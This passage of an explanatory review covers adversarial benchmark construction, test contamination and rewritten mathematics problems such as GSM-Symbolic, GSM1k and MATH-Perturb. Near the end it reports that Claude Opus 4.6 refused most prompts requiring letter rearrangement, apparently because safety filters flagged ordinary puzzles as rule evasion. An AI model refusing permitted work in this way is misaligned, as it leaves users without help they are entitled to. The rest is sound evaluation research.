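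Questions can only be written against models that already exist, and Kiela and colleagues call this a valid criticism. They assume that a group of good current models fails in roughly the places where later models will, but say there is no guarantee. They also admit that the method is expensive, with a checked item costing about $1.00 for the adversarial ANLI, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI. They hope that adversarial benchmarks will justify the expense by staying useful for longer.

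The two sides partly want different things from a test. Kiela and colleagues care most about the worst case, because people will rely on these systems in situations where errors matter. Bowman and Dahl want a higher score to mean that a model is better at the task. Items chosen because one model failed them can reveal weaknesses, but the invented example and the 18 adversaries suggest that such items are a poor basis for ranking models.

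### Training on questions that fooled a model

Even if such items make an unfair test, they might still be good training data. Bartolo and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 10,000 questions from each source and tested it on questions from every source. The table gives F1 scores.

| Training questions | Ordinary SQuAD | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
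| Ordinary SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

Training on questions written against BiDAF, the weakest model, improved RoBERTa's score on the hardest test almost as much as training on questions written against RoBERTa. The BiDAF questions also lowered its score on ordinary questions less. So training data collected with an old model can remain useful for newer ones, although a test collected that way becomes easier for them. When the researchers added all of SQuAD to the training data, the loss on ordinary questions disappeared. RoBERTa then scored between 86.5 and 86.7 on those questions, compared with 86.3 when it trained on SQuAD alone.

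The benefit of training on these questions depended on the model. After training on 10,000 questions written against it, BiDAF scored 11.6 on other questions of that kind, lower than the 15.7 it scored after training on ordinary questions. Since BERT and RoBERTa improved with the same data, the cause is probably BiDAF's design or its lack of pretraining.

These comparisons do not show whether adversarial questions are better than ordinary questions that similar workers would have written at the same time. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), by Kaushik, Kiela, Lipton and Yih, tested this by randomly assigning 984 workers to three groups, so that differences between the workers would not explain the results. Some wrote questions against a model and others wrote without one. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial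 datasets, but usually did worse on twelve test sets from other sources.

Part of the reason may be that the workers asked different kinds of questions. Romero Diaz and colleagues note that "what" and "how" questions dominated the adversarial data, while "who" and "when" questions dominated the ordinary data. A model trained on one dataset therefore gets less practice with the types of questions common in the other.

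### Twenty rounds

The randomised study had only one round of writing. Wallace and colleagues suspected that adversarial collection needs many rounds to be worthwhile, because people must find new weaknesses each time the model is updated. To make 20 rounds feasible, they used NLI with two labels and ten premises, each a paragraph from a Project Gutenberg book. In every round, each of three groups wrote 550 hypotheses. One group wrote without a model, another wrote against the same RoBERTa model throughout, and the third wrote against a model that the researchers retrained after each round.

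The researchers tested the trained models on about 980 new hypotheses for the same ten premises, which they and other specialists wrote without a model. After four rounds, the model trained on ordinary items was still ahead. After 20 rounds, the model trained on items written against the updated opponent reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary items, which implies that the latter was about 79% accurate.

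The adversarial data also helped ALBERT, a model that had played no part in the writing. ALBERT scored 83.1% when trained on the ordinary items, 84.6% on those written against the fixed model and 85.8% on those written against the updated one. It made 16% fewer errors with the last set than with the ordinary items. Wallace and colleagues estimate that each adversarial item costs about twice as much as an ordinary one, but conclude that a few adversarial items are worth more than many ordinary ones.

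The items written against the updated model were longer and more varied, with 25,600 different pairs of adjacent words compared with 23,300 in an equally large sample of the ordinary items. The hypothesis alone was also a weaker clue to the correct answer. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 69.7% on these items, compared with 75.4% on the ordinary ones.

Wallace and colleagues present the greater variety as a response to Bowman and Dahl's fear that adversarial collection makes data narrower. The response is reasonable for training data but applies less to tests, because these training sets also kept items that the model had answered correctly. A test made only of items the model got wrong would have left those out, along with the skills they require.

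The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Ordinary data did better in the early rounds of the 20-round experiment, which fits the result of the one-round study. The studies also used different kinds of test. Wallace and colleagues found a gain on new hypotheses about familiar premises. On MNLI and HANS, which have other premises, the models from all three groups did about as well as the starting model. Many rounds of adversarial writing therefore improved a model on a small set of texts, but there is no evidence here that this makes it better at inference in general.

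The tasks also differed, and Wallace and colleagues had first trained their model on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER. The results of Bartolo and colleagues suggest that such ordinary training data can protect a model from the harm of training on adversarial items alone. A long question-answering experiment that tests models on outside datasets would help separate these explanations.

### Humanity's Last Exam

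Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 benchmark of expert-level questions, used the same kind of selection with much stronger models, keeping questions that leading models had failed. A low score for one of those models is therefore partly a result of how the test was built. It does not measure how much of the experts' knowledge the model lacks, because the selection removed questions the model could answer. The retrained copies in AdversarialQA suggest that small early gains on such a test are also weak evidence of progress.

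Wrong gold labels are a particular risk in this kind of test because few people can check an expert's answer, and because strong models fail fewer of the sound questions, so mislabelled questions make up more of their failures. If 24% of the gold labels were wrong, as in the invented example above, a model that always gave the true answer would score 76%. A higher score would be suspicious, since the model might have learned the benchmark's mistakes through contamination.

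## Rewritten mathematics problems and reasoning models, 2023 to 2026

Disputed gold labels are a smaller problem in mathematics, because a program can compute the correct answer to a rewritten item. Suppose Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday. His total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. If the first two numbers are *a* and *b*, the answer is always 3*a* + *b*, so a program can produce thousands of versions along with their answers. A model is also unlikely to guess the right number.

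GSM8K, which OpenAI published in 2021, has 7,473 training and 1,319 test problems that need only the four basic operations of arithmetic. Contamination is a particular worry because the problems have been public for years and a language model may have seen them in training. If the numbers in a problem are changed so that its answer changes, a model that repeats the original answer will be wrong.

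### Four changes to one problem

The table applies four kinds of change to the kiwi problem.

| Change | The problem after the change | Correct answer | Possible reason for failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names and numbers | Leyla picks 36 pears on Friday, 71 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday | 179 | remembering the old answer, or a slip in arithmetic |
| Irrelevant clause | Five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average | 190 | using every number in the question |
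| Edit that makes the old method fail | On Sunday, Oliver picks twice his daily average for the three days | 306 | applying a remembered method |
| Altered formatting | The words are in reverse order, with an instruction to put them back | 190 | relying on the usual layout of text |

The version with the average needs a different method because Sunday's count is twice the average of all three days, including Sunday. If the total is *T*, Sunday accounts for 2*T*/3, so the 102 kiwis from Friday and Saturday are the remaining third, and *T* = 306. Someone who instead doubled the average of only Friday and Saturday might get a total of 204.

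New numbers and the edit about the average both change the correct answer, so both produce near misses. But a model can solve Leyla's problem with the same steps as Oliver's. Only the edit about the average tests whether the model notices that those steps no longer apply.

### Grade-school problems, 2023 and 2024

In 2023, Shi and colleagues released GSM-IC, which tests how irrelevant context affects language models on mathematics problems. It resembles Jia and Liang's addition of distracting sentences to SQuAD paragraphs. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the GSM-IC study showed that irrelevant context can impair performance, and that the study focused on prompting techniques.

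Mirzadeh and colleagues, who worked mainly at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates with names and numbers that could be changed. Each template had conditions, such as a division having to give a whole number. They generated 50 versions of each question, making 50 test sets of 100 questions. They checked ten versions per template by hand and reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

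Before answering, each of the 25 models saw eight solved examples with the steps written out. Another version includes a clause that seems relevant but does not affect the answer, like the one about the smaller kiwis. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
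| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers in the problems made little difference to some models' scores but lowered others by six to eight points. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered every model's score sharply. In a problem about counting kiwis, o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five kiwis described as small and answered 185 instead of 190.

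Changing only the names left the average score close to the original, while changing only the numbers lowered it more. The models were therefore not simply recalling answers from the exact wording, since new names would have disrupted that too. It is unclear whether new numbers lowered the average because the models had memorized the old ones or because the new arithmetic was harder.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made the problems longer. In one, the task is to find the price of a 60-minute call that costs less per minute after the first ten minutes. The longer versions add another price change and then a discount. With two added clauses, accuracy fell from 79.1% to 41.8% for Gemma 2 9B and from 94.9% to 88.0% for GPT-4o. This is weak evidence of a shortcut, because the longer problems need more steps and would be harder for anyone.

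They concluded that the models do not reason formally but try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. Much of the later criticism is that the experiments do not support such a general conclusion.

### A newly written parallel test

Earlier in 2024, researchers at Scale AI created GSM1k, a set of 1,205 entirely new problems in the style of GSM8K (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*). People wrote all of the problems without help from a language model. The researchers kept the set private at first to keep it out of training data.

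A lower score on new problems suggests contamination only if the new problems are no harder. The researchers therefore asked for the same mix of solution lengths as in GSM8K and selected problems whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8K. A second person solved each problem without seeing the intended solution, and the researchers discarded the problem if the two answers differed. This step alone reduced the set from 2,108 problems to 1,419.

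Given four GSM8K problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones. The new problems therefore seem to be about as easy as the GSM8K problems.

The worst-affected models scored about 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Most models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets. Models that assigned a higher probability to the GSM8K test questions, a possible sign of memorisation, tended to show a larger gap. The rank correlation was about 0.6 (*r*² = 0.36), so partial memorisation is a plausible cause but does not explain all the differences.

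### How contamination produces a gap

A short calculation shows what contamination would do to the scores. Suppose a model can work out a share *p* of problems for itself, and remembers the answers to a share *m* of the public ones, regardless of their difficulty. It scores *p* on new problems and *p* + *m*(1 − *p*) on public ones, so the gap is

*m*(1 − *p*).

If *p* is 60% and *m* is 20%, the model scores 68% on the public problems and 60% on the new ones. If *p* is 95% and *m* is still 20%, the scores are 96% and 95%. A strong model can therefore be contaminated and still show only a small gap between the two scores.

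This fits one of two explanations that Zhang and colleagues offer for the small gaps of leading models. These models may reason well enough to solve new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones, or their developers may have been more careful to keep test questions out of the training data. The researchers lean towards the first explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for only one model.

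The calculation also shows why a drop caused by contamination is not evidence that a model cannot do the task. Contamination raises the score on the public test but not on new problems, so the score on new problems is the better measure of ability. Phi-2 scored about 6% lower on GSM1k than on the public test but still solved over half of the new problems, so it had learned some grade-school mathematics, though less than its public score implied.

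Another possible sign of memorisation is a correct answer without any working. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, cut off the written reasoning of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and made them answer at once. On translated GSM8K problems, a 32-billion-parameter model got around 20% right in several widely used languages with no written reasoning. On harder contest problems, early answers were rarely correct. They attribute most of the correct early answers to calculation inside the network but also report partial memorisation. Giving the same problems new numbers would help distinguish calculation from memorisation.

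### Chance variation on 100 problems

Before explaining a gap, one has to know whether it is larger than chance would produce. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, argue that most of the gaps in GSM-Symbolic are not. Their model treats each answer as an independent draw that is correct with probability *p*. The number of correct answers out of *N* then has the standard deviation

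√(*Np*(1 − *p*)).

If a model's true accuracy is 90%, its score on 100 problems has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3 points. About 95% of the time, the score will be within 1.96 standard deviations, or about 6 points, of 90. The same model could score 85 on one set and 95 on another even if the two sets were equally difficult.

Mirzadeh and colleagues were surprised by how much scores varied between their 50 sets of 100 rewritten problems. Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst scores were about 15 points apart, but chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 17 points. The model averaged 82.1%, so chance would give its scores on sets of 100 problems a standard deviation of 3.8 points, and the best and worst of 50 independent sets are typically about 4.5 standard deviations apart.

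The actual standard deviation is slightly smaller, probably because some templates are much easier than others. Suppose a model always solves 80 of the 100 templates and solves the other 20 half the time. It still averages 90%, but only those 20 templates add variation, so the standard deviation is √(20 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 2.2 points instead of 3.

Averaging over 50 sets makes the score on the rewritten questions quite precise, but the score on the originals comes from only 100 questions. Phi-3.5-mini's score of 88.0% on the originals has a standard error of about 3.2 points. Its drop of 5.9 points on the rewritten questions is less than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

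Ivanova and colleagues found no significant difference for 21 of the 25 models. Three did significantly worse on the rewritten questions, and the base version of Llama 3 8B did significantly better. Two of these four results are doubtful. In the published table, the base versions of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B have the same scores on the rewritten questions as their instruction-tuned versions, although their scores on the original questions differ by 13 and 17 points. The repeated values may be copying errors.

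Many small drops in the same direction can still be evidence together. But related models tend to make similar mistakes, so 25 models do not provide 25 independent results. Ivanova and colleagues therefore picked one model from each of seven families. The drop was barely significant for the largest models (*p* = 0.047) and not quite significant for the smallest (*p* = 0.078). The losses from irrelevant clauses, however, were significant for every model.

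In a later version of their article, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results on new names and numbers are not significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a grade-school problem should solve it every time, whatever the names, and that someone who doesn't should fail every time. On this view, the score of a model that truly reasons would hardly vary, so even variation that looks like chance is a sign that the model doesn't fully understand the problems. They show that Gemma 2 9B sometimes failed a question with new names after solving the original.

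The two sides are partly answering different questions. Ivanova and colleagues ask whether a model's average is lower on rewritten problems, and the data give only weak evidence that it is. Mirzadeh and colleagues care about consistency on each problem, as did the researchers who wrote contrast sets. A model that solves a problem but fails it after the names change is inconsistent, since the arithmetic is the same. But this does not show that the model relies on remembered solutions, because a model that reasons but occasionally makes mistakes would produce the same pattern.

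### Do larger numbers explain the drop?

Ivanova and colleagues also point out that the new numbers are often larger than the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template, about a child's toys, replaces the original total of 62 toys with a number between 100 and 500, and the original 14 bouncy balls with a number between 85 and 200.

To estimate the effect, Ivanova and colleagues tested two models on plain addition and used the results to predict how often each would get all three sums in the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, they predicted 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was only 0.8 points.

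The estimate for Phi-3.5-mini is probably too high for arithmetic within a worked solution. It implies that the model would fail about 13% of these problems through addition errors alone, even with small numbers, but it gets only 12% of the original questions wrong in total. One template also cannot show what happens on the other 99.

Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the arithmetic in Gemma 2 9B's solutions and found that 98.9% of calculations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the rewritten questions. If a problem needs four calculations and any error makes the answer wrong, 0.989⁴ = 95.7% of solutions would have no arithmetic errors on GSM8K, compared with 0.983⁴ = 93.4% on the rewritten questions. Arithmetic would then explain a little over two of the eight percentage points that the model lost.

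Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the original models, all with public weights and fewer than 30 billion parameters. Their statistical model gives each template its own difficulty, so it compares each original question with versions of the same question. This addresses a weakness in the earlier analysis, which lacked results for individual questions. The difference between original and rewritten questions was significant for 8 of the 20 models, before any correction for multiple tests. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 tests.

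They confirmed that the numbers in the rewritten questions tend to be larger than in the originals. To measure their effect, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in a question:

*γ* = Σ log₁₀(*n*).

For the kiwi problem, *γ* is log₁₀ 44 + log₁₀ 58 = 3.4. Replacing the numbers with 440 and 580 raises *γ* to 5.4, because each added zero increases it by one. When Długosz and colleagues took *γ* into account, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Large numbers may not have caused the whole drop in those four, since an effect too small to detect with these data may remain.

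The researchers also changed the solved examples that the models saw before each question. When the examples were short Python programs and a computer ran the calculations the model wrote, Phi-2's drop disappeared, which suggests that its main difficulty was arithmetic. Gemma 2B's drop disappeared when the examples first listed the given quantities, so the model may have had trouble keeping track of what each number referred to. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the researchers found no better explanation than patterns learned from training data. They caution that they based these diagnoses only on the models' answers.

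Arithmetic mistakes count as failures if the task is to solve the whole problem, but they don't support the disputed claim that a model cannot work out which operations to perform.

Most of this research is in English. Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, describes MGSM-Pro, which gives each problem five versions with different names, digits and irrelevant context. In tests across nine languages, performance dropped sharply in many of the languages with little training text when the digits were changed.

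### Irrelevant clauses and the conventions of exam questions

The large drops with irrelevant clauses cannot be due to chance, but they may be due to how the models interpreted the question. Exam questions usually contain only relevant information, so a pupil who reads that five kiwis were smaller than average may decide that those five should not count. If the models did the same, their answer of 185 was a wrong guess about what the examiner wanted rather than a failure to reason.

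This defence is weaker for some items than others. In one, Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75 each, ten notebooks at $11 each and a ream of paper at $19, and the question is what he should pay *now*, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The answer is $291. OpenAI's o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90, which is what he would have paid last year. Because the question specifies "now", the usual convention does not excuse the mistake.

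Mirzadeh and colleagues showed the models eight solved problems that also contained irrelevant clauses, with solutions that ignored them. These examples should have taught the models that some information did not matter, but Llama 3 8B did no better than before, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. A misunderstanding about the type of question is therefore unlikely to explain these two models' errors. The researchers do not report how people answered the items, which would have shown how natural other readings of them are.

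*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic (2026)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a new version of the test, run in March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the original items with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses, 945 of which were usable. GPT-5.5 then classified each one as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant.

Only 117 of the 945 clauses passed the check for irrelevance. In one rejected clause, three of a basketball player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could well change the number of points. One that passed was about a discount for buying 50 or more anchors, in a problem about a smaller purchase.

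With all the clauses included, the drop was almost the same as in 2024. With only the 117 approved clauses, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the losses was significant. Claude Opus also judged the clauses and often disagreed with the other judge. One judge kept 36% of the clauses and the other kept 12%, but the drop was not significant with either selection.

The result shows that a clause meant to be irrelevant can easily matter. It is weaker evidence that the original items were unfair, because their clauses were different. The filter may also have made the test too easy. A language model is likely to call a clause ambiguous if models tend to use it when solving the problem, so the filter could remove exactly the items that models get wrong, which is the reverse of adversarial filtering. Having people answer both the kept and the rejected items would show whether the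 rejected ones are ambiguous to human readers too.

The 2024 scores are a poor guide to how the newer models perform. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered questions with clearly irrelevant clauses almost as well as ordinary questions. When a clause was not clearly irrelevant, their mistakes may often have come from reasonable readings of the question.

### Edits that make the old method fail

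A model that has learned one method per type of problem can pass every test that changes only the numbers. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of shortcut in harder problems. They started with the hardest level of MATH, a benchmark drawn from American high-school contests. Twelve doctoral students with strong backgrounds in mathematics made two edited versions of each problem, changing as little as possible.

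The original method still works on the simple version of each problem but not on the hard version. Both versions have a new answer, and another annotator checked each one. The researchers also reviewed every problem where o1-mini's answer differed from the annotators' and found the annotators right each time. This left 279 problems with both versions.

In one of the original problems, ten people sit around a table and three are chosen at random to give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three sit next to each other. Of the 120 possible groups of three, ten are in consecutive seats, so the answer is 10/120 = 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a specific order, and the first presenter must sit next to the second and the second next to the third.

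The three presenters must still sit together, but now the second presenter must sit in the middle. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices. The second presenter can be any of ten people, and the two neighbours can present in either order, so 20 choices qualify. The answer is 20/720 = 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's response recognised that all three must sit together, but then followed the solution to the original problem and gave 1/12.

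The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 18 models.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

All 18 models did worse on the hard edits. The annotators deliberately wrote these problems to need more advanced mathematics, so even a model that read each one correctly would probably score lower. The size of the drop therefore does not show how often the models applied the method from the original problem.

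The researchers read 20 wrong solutions from cases where a model had failed the hard version of a problem but solved the original or the simple one. They estimate that 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's came from applying a remembered method or assuming that the original conditions still held. If each estimate comes from 20 solutions, that is eight and five cases, and the true share for o1-mini could be from about 20% to 60%.

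o1-mini failed 60 of the 279 hard versions. If 40% of those failures came from misapplying the old method, it made that mistake on at most about 24 versions, or 9% of the total. This weakness does not mean that the model usually recites old solutions. The failures were also inconsistent. In 20 attempts at the round-table problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right half the time, and only 30% of its mistakes followed the old solution.

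Showing a model the original problem with its solution could also do harm. Huang and colleagues found that models sometimes missed the small difference between the original and rewritten problems and copied the original method.

The simple edits provide a separate check for memorisation, because 164 of the 279 problems came from MATH's training set and 115 from its test set. MetaMath-13B, an older model specialised in mathematics, solved 32.3% of the original training problems but only 7.3% after the simple edits. Its score on the test problems rose from 5.2% to 7.8%. Much of its success on the original training problems apparently came from memorisation. Most newer models showed much smaller differences. GPT-4o, for instance, fell from 68.9% to 61.0% on the training problems and from 64.4% to 63.5% on the test problems.

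### Altered formatting in 2026

Changing the numbers in a contest problem can make the arithmetic harder, and changing the conditions can require harder mathematics. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, avoided both by changing only how the text appears. They applied 13 changes to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students. A program can reverse each change exactly, so the mathematics and the answer stay the same.

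Some changes replace words with their opposites and include a list of what each word now means. Others reverse the word order or mix two problems together, word by word or letter by letter. Still others write the text into a grid, for example down one column and up the next. The prompt explains how to undo the change, except when the change only adds "not not", which cancels out.

The test, published in April 2026, covered eight models. GPT-5.4's score fell by an average of 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 52%, mainly because it refused to answer most prompts that required rearranging letters. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged these prompts as attempts to get around its rules, but they did not test this. The refusals make the model less useful for such prompts but don't show how well it does mathematics.

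The other five models have public weights, and several lost far more. Nemotron 7B had the largest average loss, given as 53% in the main text and 54% in the abstract, followed by Qwen3-30B at 47%. All the models did fairly well with the changes to words. The open-weight models did worst when the order of the text changed or its letters were separated, and some scored 0% on the hardest versions.

The direction of the text could affect scores even when the rule was equally simple. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text ran back and forth across the rows of a grid and 65% when it ran up and down the columns. Qwen3-30B's scores for the same two layouts were 16% and about 1%. Models receive text in chunks that often contain several letters, and writing the text vertically breaks these chunks apart.

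These results show that the weaker models could not reliably recover the problem and then solve it. They do not show that the models solved ordinary AIME problems by a shortcut, because a model that never recovers the question cannot apply the mathematics it has learned. Asking each model only to restore the text would help separate failures to recover the problem from failures to solve it. The researchers say that a person with pen and paper could easily undo the changes, but they report no test of this.

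The limit on answer length may also have affected the results. The researchers stopped each answer after about 32,000 tokens and counted it as wrong if the model had not finished. Nemotron 7B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens on problems arranged around the edge of a rectangle and got none of them right. Some of its attempts may have ended before it reached an answer, although a higher limit would not necessarily have helped.

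In a further experiment without the decoding step, the researchers gave the models several ordinary, unrelated problems in one prompt and scored only the last. Every open-weight model they tested became less accurate on it as the number of earlier problems grew, while the closed models were less affected. The last problem was unchanged, so neither disguised text nor harder mathematics can explain the loss. In the models examined, up to 16.5% of attention in some layers still went to the earlier problems, and the researchers attribute the loss to this. They did not show that reducing this share would restore accuracy.
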